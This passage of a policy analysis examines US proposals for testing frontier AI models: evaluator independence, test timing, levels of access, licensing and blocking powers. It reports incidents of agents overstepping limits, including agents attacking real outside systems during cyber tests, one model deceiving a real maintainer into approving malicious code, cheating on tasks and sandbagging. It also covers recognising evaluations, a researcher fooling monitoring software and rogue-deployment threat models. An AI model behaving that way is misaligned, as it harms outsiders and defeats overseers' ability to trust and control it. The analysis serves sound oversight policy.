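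Some protection from liability makes practical sense, because a small organization could not pay a billion-dollar judgment and few insurers would cover one. Without a limit, no sensible organization would apply for a license. But the bill protects a careless evaluator almost as well as a diligent one. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would keep the organizations in business and give their insurers a reason to check their work. The immunity doesn't extend to the developer, whom victims could still sue under ordinary law.

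### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act's December draft would give government evaluators working inside frontier developers continuing access to models and records. California legislators are considering a private version, the Assure Act, which would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 7, 2026).

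The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for embedding evaluators. Testing only before release would have missed the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. An embedded evaluator might also have followed up on the warning signs in late May. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn asked the Senate for employee-level access, which comes close to embedding.

People who work beside a company's staff for years may start to see problems as the company does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this by normally moving its resident inspectors after seven years at most. It stations at least two of them at each American nuclear power plant. The power companies pay fees to the commission but can't choose or dismiss the inspectors.

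Even so, the system has failed badly. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission had inspectors at the plant while this was happening. Its inspector general later found that it had let the plant delay a shutdown for a safety inspection, largely to save the owner money. Having inspectors on site didn't ensure that they looked in the right place, or that their superiors would act when doing so was expensive for the owner.

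An AI evaluator would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, who checks a slowly changing plant against its license. A developer may start thousands of agents in a day and change its training methods within a week. Two evaluators per company could attend meetings and read incident reports, but they would need automated tools and a larger outside team to keep track of the agents and training changes. A developer sued after an accident might also argue that the government's evaluator had seen the system and raised no objection. Congress could prevent that by stating that an evaluator's presence does not count as approval.

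### Audits without agreed methods

Khan's most serious objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that it requires audits and evaluations before anyone has the methods to carry them out. Evaluators have no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward self-improving AI, or even risks from cyberattacks and weapons. The pool of qualified private auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, makes a related point in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). CDT favors outside assessment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest, but finds it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

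The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable protection depends on measurements that don't yet exist. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a verification organization expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 6%, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and people who are good at testing models have no special skill in forecasting the models' economic benefits.

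Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that a legislature can't write perfect rules for a technology that moves this fast, so the law should set a goal and let competing organizations improve their methods. The FRONTIER Act does not write any single test into law. Under this approach, the lack of a settled method of measurement is a reason to license several evaluators and compare them.

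Competition will improve the tests only if someone rewards accuracy. Bullock objects to Anthropic's draft because a developer that chooses its own evaluator has more reason to reward a quick and favorable report. The FRONTIER Act provides one useful check by letting the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. If the department used that power regularly and published how often the results differed, evaluators would have a reason to be careful.

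OpenAI's blueprint partly anticipates Khan's objection. It would add duties gradually as CAISI gained staff, and would have the center develop standards and fund new assessment groups. Khan replies that this work will take years and belongs near the start of the timetable. Otherwise, Congress might override state laws before the federal system replacing them can function.

The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem. The largest developers don't have to use a licensed assessment organization until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. This avoids requiring companies to do something they can't, but if no applicant qualifies for a license, the requirement never takes effect. Legislators could easily add a fallback that has CAISI do the assessments itself if nobody has a license after 18 months.

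Khan goes further and asks why Congress should create a private industry for about five customers. The federal government uses accredited private assessors to check cloud computing services because it has too many services to check by itself. It could assess five AI developers directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Khan accepts that the number of assessments may grow as companies release more versions and use more models internally, which would justify using both government and private assessors.

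The lack of methods would affect government testers too, because they have no better way to measure loss of control than private testers do. But it is a reason to start with dangers that evaluators can already measure reasonably well, such as hacking, and to describe results on the others as opinions. It is also a reason to fund research into methods now, whoever ends up using them.

### Different testers for different dangers

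Sen. Cantwell's framework would have both government and private testers examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met NIST's standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test.

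This division fits the evidence, since the government holds the secrets of weapon design, while Apollo and METR have done much of the public work on deception and autonomous agents. It also keeps a failure at CAISI or a dispute with the White House from stopping every test. Cyberattacks belong on both lists because intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers can do and private firms see most of the attacks.

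The coalition of campaign groups did not specify whether officials or private firms should do the testing. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies use them, even internally. A licensed firm could meet these conditions, but the six companies' voluntary auditors could not.

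The Frontier Model Forum does not back a particular bill, but Meserole's advice to strengthen existing channels first would leave most testing with developers and CAISI for now. Under any of these arrangements, outside evaluators would need the fuller disclosure that Painter of METR requested.

Republicans have not agreed on who should do the testing either. Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told reporters in the fall that he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. That phrase could describe a licensed company or a federal laboratory, and a bill would have to specify who appoints the judges.

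## Setting the timing, access and conditions of tests

Two laws could both require an "independent evaluation", yet one might give testers three days with a public interface and the other three months with access to the company's own records. Drafters therefore have to decide when testing starts, what the developer must show the testers, and how the testers will keep the model from harming anyone during the test.

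### Four points in a model's life

Training takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model along the way, which evaluators can test before training ends. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, called for tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Starting from 10^25 operations, that rule would call for tests at 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, which fall below and above California's threshold. A half-trained model may lack skills that later stages bring out, so a reassuring score at this point is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

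Before public release, a company usually deploys a model internally, and staff use it on the company's own code and experiments. Most bills concentrate on public release. Testers can also test again at intervals after release, because users keep finding new tools and methods. In an early account of its work, UK AISI described testing models before and after release, and thought testing at intervals across the whole life cycle would be better still.

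| Measure | When testing or review takes place |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer reports at release, and normally sends the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Before release |
| AI Safety Board bill | From 45 days before release |
| MONITOR Act | Before release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before release, with periodic checks that include internal use |
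| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Annual audit; for the largest developers, continuous monitoring and a report at least every six months |
| SAFE AI Act | Continuously, from inside the company |
| EU code of practice | Before release, and at trigger points the developer sets in advance, such as an amount of training compute |

#### The case for testing before internal use

In spring 2026, most federal proposals still treated release as the moment of danger. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group objected that companies use their most capable models internally first, often for months, and that no federal framework covered that period. The July incidents provided an example, since the model mainly behind the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI kept for internal research. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn of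 Apollo wrote afterward, in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). At the Senate hearing in September, Painter described the attack as part of an industry-wide pattern (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), and Hobbhahn asked for access throughout development.

Hobbhahn's claim is right about loss of control but too broad for misuse. A criminal can't use a model that only employees can reach, so release still matters when the risk is that a model will help someone with weapons or cyberattacks. It matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Internal use and release also call for different tests. Before internal use, evaluators mainly need to know how the model behaves with an employee's permissions and whether the company would notice if it misbehaved. Before release, they need to know whether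 outsiders can get past the safeguards.

Developers could fairly object to a compulsory test before every internal use, because a research team may try hundreds of versions in a month. A law could instead require a test when a developer changes what a model is allowed to do, such as when it first lets the model change code or launch experiments without a person approving each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment and covers unreleased models, so at least one developer already works this way to some extent.

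### A 45-day calendar

The AI Safety Board bill, which opponents have blocked, would give reviewers access to a model 45 days before release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, so under the bill, reviewers would have needed access by September 25.

Anthropic had released the previous version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 69 days earlier. Under the same rule, reviewers would have received that version by July 18. The company would then have had 24 days between launching one model and handing over the next, and reviewers would have had an Anthropic model to review for 45 of every 69 days. If five developers released models at that rate, reviewers would have had an average of just over three models at a time (5 × 45 ÷ 69), a heavy workload for an agency with a few dozen specialists.

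A 45-day wait would delay each model but need not make releases less frequent, because the developer can train the next model while reviewers study the last one. The delay would do the most harm in cybersecurity, where defenders want better tools for finding software flaws as soon as possible. An early-access exception for approved defenders would reduce that harm, but it would let some outsiders use the model before reviewers finish.

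Reviewers may also test a different version of the model from the one customers get. If every change restarted the review period, a developer that fixed a flaw on day 40 would have to wait until day 85. But a developer could submit a weak early version and keep training it if changes never restarted the review. A workable rule would let developers strengthen safeguards freely and require a short retest when further training raised the model's scores by more than a set margin.

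#### What twice-yearly reviews would miss

METR carried out company-wide risk assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Between the two rounds, Anthropic announced Mythos and followed it with Mythos 5, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents attacked real targets during tests at OpenAI and UK AISI.

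Fixed review dates would not have helped. If a law had required reviews on July 1 and January 1, the July review would have come a few weeks before both incidents. By the January review, customers would have had Mythos 5.1 for 122 days and Mythos 5.2 for 53. A developer that releases a model every 69 days would release two or three models between reviews.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the largest developers would be monitored continuously, with reports every six months, so a verification organization could notice a new model early if the developer let it see unreleased models. Smaller covered developers would have only the annual audit. Periodic reviews suit things that change slowly, such as a company's security staffing, but new models and new permissions need to trigger their own reviews.

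Testing schedules are unreliable when developers grant access voluntarily. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic let American organizations test Mythos 5.1 before release but, for the first time, declined to submit a model to UK AISI. UK AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A 45-day rule passed in Washington would secure access for American reviewers, but British reviewers would still have to negotiate for it.

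### Levels of access

Testers who use the public interface see what customers see. This is useful for checking whether safeguards hold but not for measuring ability, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. Axios reported that testers also often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days for testing when they used to get weeks.

Suppose a team wants to run 200 tasks with ten attempts each, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens. The full set would use 4 billion tokens, which would take five and a half days of continuous testing at 500,000 tokens a minute. If four teams shared the connection equally, it would take 22 days. A statute that guarantees access for a fixed period but doesn't guarantee capacity could leave testers with a quarter of their results on the release date.

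At the second level of access, the developer turns the safeguards off, so refusals no longer hide what the model can do. A third level adds the model's written reasoning. Without it, a tester who sees a low score has to guess whether the model lacks the skill or is deliberately holding back. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that the model was probably not holding back on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the review caught many cases of cheating, and that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its measurements.

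Internal records are the deepest level. They include incident logs, details of training and evidence of how staff use the model. Three METR reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments show how much access affects the outcome:

- In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR had some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.
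- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.
- In November, after much deeper access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

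A legislature would want to know about that last disagreement, because an early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. METR could raise the disagreement with some authority because it had seen evidence that was not public.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked separately at what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether the companies would stop them.

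METR assessed the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence on conduct included 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived people or both. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of the apparently successful runs on the hardest test tasks involved cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to. It knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The 44 incidents were collected rather than sampled, from public reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. A company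 that looks harder for incidents will contribute more of them, so the count is not a sound basis for ranking developers.

To test the third question, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The advocacy group's post quotes the researcher calling this "a pretty severe vulnerability". But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find the monitors very hard to beat.

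METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Part of that reassurance depends on people and monitors being able to read the models' reasoning, and that part has since weakened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) found that several properties that make monitoring possible were in decline. METR had planned for this by designing the assessment to be repeatable. It also argued for assessing a whole company periodically, because a report on one model at release would miss unreleased models that the company uses for its own work.

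Four companies joined METR's voluntary exercise. They could withdraw without any public record that they had taken part, and could redact the appendices about themselves, but they had no power to approve the final report. Congress could make participation compulsory and prohibit withdrawal while leaving most of METR's method unchanged.

### Secrecy and security

Developers worry that outsiders will leak what they see, and rivals would pay a lot for it. This concern limited what METR could publish in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help its rivals move faster.

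The explanation is believable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up a laboratory's research is close to instructions for doing the same. But a legislature also needs that information most if it fears that AI research will outrun supervision. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting METR disclose that the company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended on hidden evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A law could go further by sending the unredacted version to cleared officials, as the FRONTIER Act would do with safety frameworks.

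Giving testers a copy of a model's weights also raises the risk of theft, and they rarely need one. They can run the model on the developer's computers, and a researcher who needs internal records can work in the developer's offices. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights. A government store holding the weights of several frontier models would be among the most attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, so drafters should ask for copies only for classified tests that can't run outside government facilities.

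Some secrets come from the tester. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying twenty would give the evaluator twenty working ways into other people's computers and would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to 13% of CAISI's $15 million.

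### Tests that miss an ability

Tests are most often misleading because testers put in too little effort. Time limits and usage caps have the same effect even when everyone tries hard.

A law can't specify the right tools for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can require evaluators to report the effort behind each score and to test at several levels of computation. If a model solves 20% of tasks with one unit of computation, 30% with two and 40% with four, its score is still rising when the test ends, and an attacker with more computation will do better. A score that stays at 30% from the second unit on is better evidence of a real limit, but a model that deliberately underperforms could produce the same result, so testers also need the model's reasoning and answers to questions like those on METR's checklist.

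Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. If a model appears to solve half the tasks but cheated on 16% of those, its true score is 42%. A person or a program has to read the transcripts to detect the cheating.

### Models that recognize a test

According to UK AISI's December report on monitoring, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the figure doesn't show how many of the results are worthless.

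If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior under those conditions is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean runs is only about 5%. In the worst case, however, the model might have suspected a test in 960 of the runs and behaved well only for that reason. Only the other 40 runs would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%. A legislator who heard "no misbehavior in 1,000 runs" would think the test had ruled out much lower rates than that.

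Anthropic has its own measure, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states and a judge scores how far awareness of a test affected the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the company's figure for Mythos 5.2 as 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, since a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior, and wants the company to measure and publish it. That would be a sensible requirement in a reporting rule. Evaluators could compare a model's behavior in runs where it suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, or compare tests with records of ordinary use. Using those records would raise privacy questions that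 legislators would have to settle in the statute.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran UK AISI's July scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as unreal. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result, because today's models so often suggest that they might be in a simulation.

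Newer Claude models behaved better in that scenario, but the two organizations that studied it disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports the competing explanations, better training and greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would be good news for the public, and a passing result can't show which explanation is right.

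### Tests that cause harm

Testers measure a model's ability more accurately when they remove its safeguards, give it good tools and allow it many attempts. These conditions also make the model more dangerous, so containment becomes more important.

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

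Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs did. The comparison is weakened because the runs were not independent: some later agents used material that an earlier one had left online. Errors in the setup also led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but others went outside the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

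The behavior began on July 25. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and UK AISI noticed the behavior on July 28 through its general security monitoring. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI admitted it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, monitoring runs during the test and can block an action, and test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that most testing could resume. A two-month pause is disruptive when developers release models every ten weeks, which is a practical reason to build containment before testing starts.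 Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Private testing had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests built by one partner. The partner told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, when it was gathering material for METR and came across a set of transcripts that its search had missed. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The episode is a good argument for requiring testers to keep their logs, and for outside review, since METR's request led Anthropic to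 the fourth case.

In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (July 31, 2026), Public Citizen, ARI and dozens of other groups asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack and consider stronger legal safeguards for testing. They complained that companies could run consequential tests without enforceable containment standards. The letter doesn't draft such a standard, but UK AISI's changes would make a reasonable start. Congress could also require testers to keep transcripts for a set period, check that each task has a legitimate solution, and notify any outside parties a test affects.

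Sealing a test completely would make it less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. Evaluators can recover some realism by copying the websites and software a task needs into the closed network, though they can't copy everything an attacker might use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that such measures help but don't solve the basic problem, because it is hard to build a secure environment for something much smarter than its builders. For the strongest models, a legislature may have to accept somewhat less accurate measurements of cyber ability in exchange for safer tests. The standard it chooses should also bind contractors, since an outside partner built the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

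## Deciding what follows from a bad result

Suppose a model breaks into most of the networks on a cyber range three weeks before its planned release. The law could make the developer publish the score and let it decide what else to do, or it could let an official stop the release. American proposals in late 2026 range from mandatory publication to a ban.

| Consequence | What the developer must do | Example |
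|---|---|---|
| Publication | Report the result, then decide for itself | SB 53 (California) |
| Duty to correct | Fix the weakness or apply the safeguards it promised | SB 53's rule that large developers follow their own frameworks |
| Delay | Wait a fixed time while reviewers work | AI Safety Board bill |
| Blocking power | Stop if an official or court orders it | SAFE AI Act; revised FRONTIER Act |
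| License | Wait until a regulator approves the release | MONITOR Act |
| Emergency halt | Shut down or restrict a model already in use | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Limit on pace | Keep the growth of its models' abilities, or its research effort, under a ceiling | SAFE AI Act; SB 27 (California) |
| Ban | Never build the system | Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill |

The states have mostly chosen to require publication. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A published result helps only people who can act on it. A hospital can decline to buy a model with an alarming score, but it can't stop a criminal from using that model against it.

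A blocking power and a license requirement both let an official stop a release, but if the official does nothing, the model comes out on schedule under a blocking power and stays inside the company under a license requirement. An overworked agency will therefore tend to let dangerous models through under a blocking power and hold up harmless ones under a license requirement. The burden of proof usually differs too, since the government has to show that a model is dangerous in order to block it, while a company applying for a license has to show that its model is safe enough.

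### Licensing since 2023

Sam Altman made licensing a serious proposal in Congress on May 16, 2023, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening remarks, he suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of ability. When Sen. John Kennedy (R-La.) asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman went further and called for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check that companies met them.

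Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Her approach works well for a hiring tool but poorly for a dangerous ability that no company intends to sell, such as writing malware.

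Timing is also a practical problem for the FDA comparison. A standard review of a new drug takes about ten months, and Anthropic recently released two versions of Mythos 69 days apart. At that rate, a developer would have four more models ready before the agency had decided on the first.

In September 2023 Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley, the subcommittee's chair and senior Republican, published a short framework whose main proposal was an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. License holders would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. Licensing companies is less disruptive than licensing each model, because a company in good standing can release several models under one license. But it gives officials less chance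 to examine a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The senators' 2025 bill was more modest. It sets no score that a model must reach, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a license-like rule under which a developer could not deploy a system until it met the bill's safety criteria. The stated purpose in the U.S. Senate text is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. Officials could gather that data for years without gaining the power to refuse a release.

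Altman's position had changed by May 8, 2025, when Ted Cruz asked him at a Senate Commerce hearing how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a heavy-handed process of prior approval. Altman called the idea disastrous. The question didn't rule out a lighter license like the one Altman had proposed two years earlier, but he didn't mention it. The question was also misleading about Europe, since the EU's AI Act does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model. It requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, test the models and reduce their risks.

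By June 2026 OpenAI had taken a position between Altman's two. Its blueprint would require the most capable models to take a federal test before release, but a bad result could not block their release. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A developer can consistently support standards and oppose a federal veto, so legislators should ask OpenAI which standards, if broken, ought to stop a release.

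### Licensing without a law

The executive branch acted before Congress settled this question. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' hacking skills. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

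The Institute for Law & AI had already criticized one federal intervention as an improvised response using powers not designed for frontier AI. It argued that even if the decision was right, the company had no due process, and that Congress should fix this as soon as possible. An informal, unpublished system has most of the drawbacks of licensing, including delay and political favoritism, but lacks an applicant's usual right to see the criteria and appeal. Opponents of a licensing statute therefore need to explain how they would end the informal system, since defeating a bill would leave it in place.

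### What the new proposals would allow

Hashim and colleagues observe that Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect put the administration's practice into law. Schiff acted because Congress had already let technology companies regulate themselves once. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he pointed to social media as the failure that lawmakers must not repeat.

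The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer could comply with every reporting duty and still not know what result would lead to a block. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set standards first. Federal evaluators would test models before developers used them internally or released them, and the Commerce secretary could block dangerous ones.

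The SAFE AI Act has a separate emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. A developer that kept releasing a model every 69 days would release seven or eight in that time. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, but Congress could have testing of cyber abilities begin earlier, since usable tests already exist.

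#### Stopping a model already in use

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. According to Lieu's office, it covers companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally models that took at least $100 million in computing power to develop. Those companies would have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. After an incident, they would also have to keep forensic records, including the model's weights.

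The duty to build the switch may matter more than the power to use it. A large developer runs its model on many machines for many customers, so throttling could stop a dangerous group of agents without taking the model away from a hospital that uses it to schedule operations. But a switch works only on computers the developer controls, so it could not stop someone else from running stolen or published weights. When OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, shutting down the model would have stopped the agents from planning further steps, but any programs they had left behind could have kept running.

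#### A duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted both a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks later failed. A duty of care, which California's vetoed SB 1047 also contained, requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

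American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

burden < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose that fixing a model's safeguards would cost $40 million, including lost sales, and would cut the chance of an attack causing $1.5 billion in damage from 5% to 1%. The fix would avoid $60 million in expected damage, so a careful developer would make it. If it cut the chance only to 3%, it would avoid $30 million in expected damage, and skipping it would not be negligent by this formula.

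A duty of care adapts to new dangers without new legislation, because "reasonable" precautions change as the technology does. But a court normally decides whether a company was careful only after someone has been harmed. Developers would also have to guess at probabilities that evaluators can't yet measure. The negotiators were therefore sensible to pair the duty with a blocking power, since the duty would cover ordinary carelessness and the power could stop the worst cases before they cause harm.

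### The threshold in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's October draft has the most demanding test for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

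The department could not then issue an order. According to Hashim, it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either. In most regulation, the agency acts first and the company sues, and judges give some weight to the agency's factual findings. Under the draft, the company could carry on until the government won in court.

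Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected to what a judge must weigh when deciding whether to block a model. The draft lists the harm that a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about the danger anyway, because the department has to prove it. The list could still matter in a close case, because it contains only reasons to refuse the order.

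Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier development. His argument is strongest for the states, whose courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. At the federal level, the draft would create an explicit but narrow route to a blocking order. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, complained that Congress would be overriding state safety laws without creating a federal system that could change with the technology. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never define what counts as a safe model.

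An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, the company promised to revise the language on state laws. In that reply, the company didn't defend the blocking threshold. A better defense is that the administration had already acted against Anthropic, and an independent judge would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim also credits the draft with useful provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

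Much depends on the word "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court read it to require a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later. A judge following that reading might accept that a model able to cripple a hospital network is an imminent threat on the day of its release, while another might require evidence that someone was about to use it. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by letting the department impose a short hold on its own and requiring a court to approve any extension. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a federal court issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days.

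### One finding under six regimes

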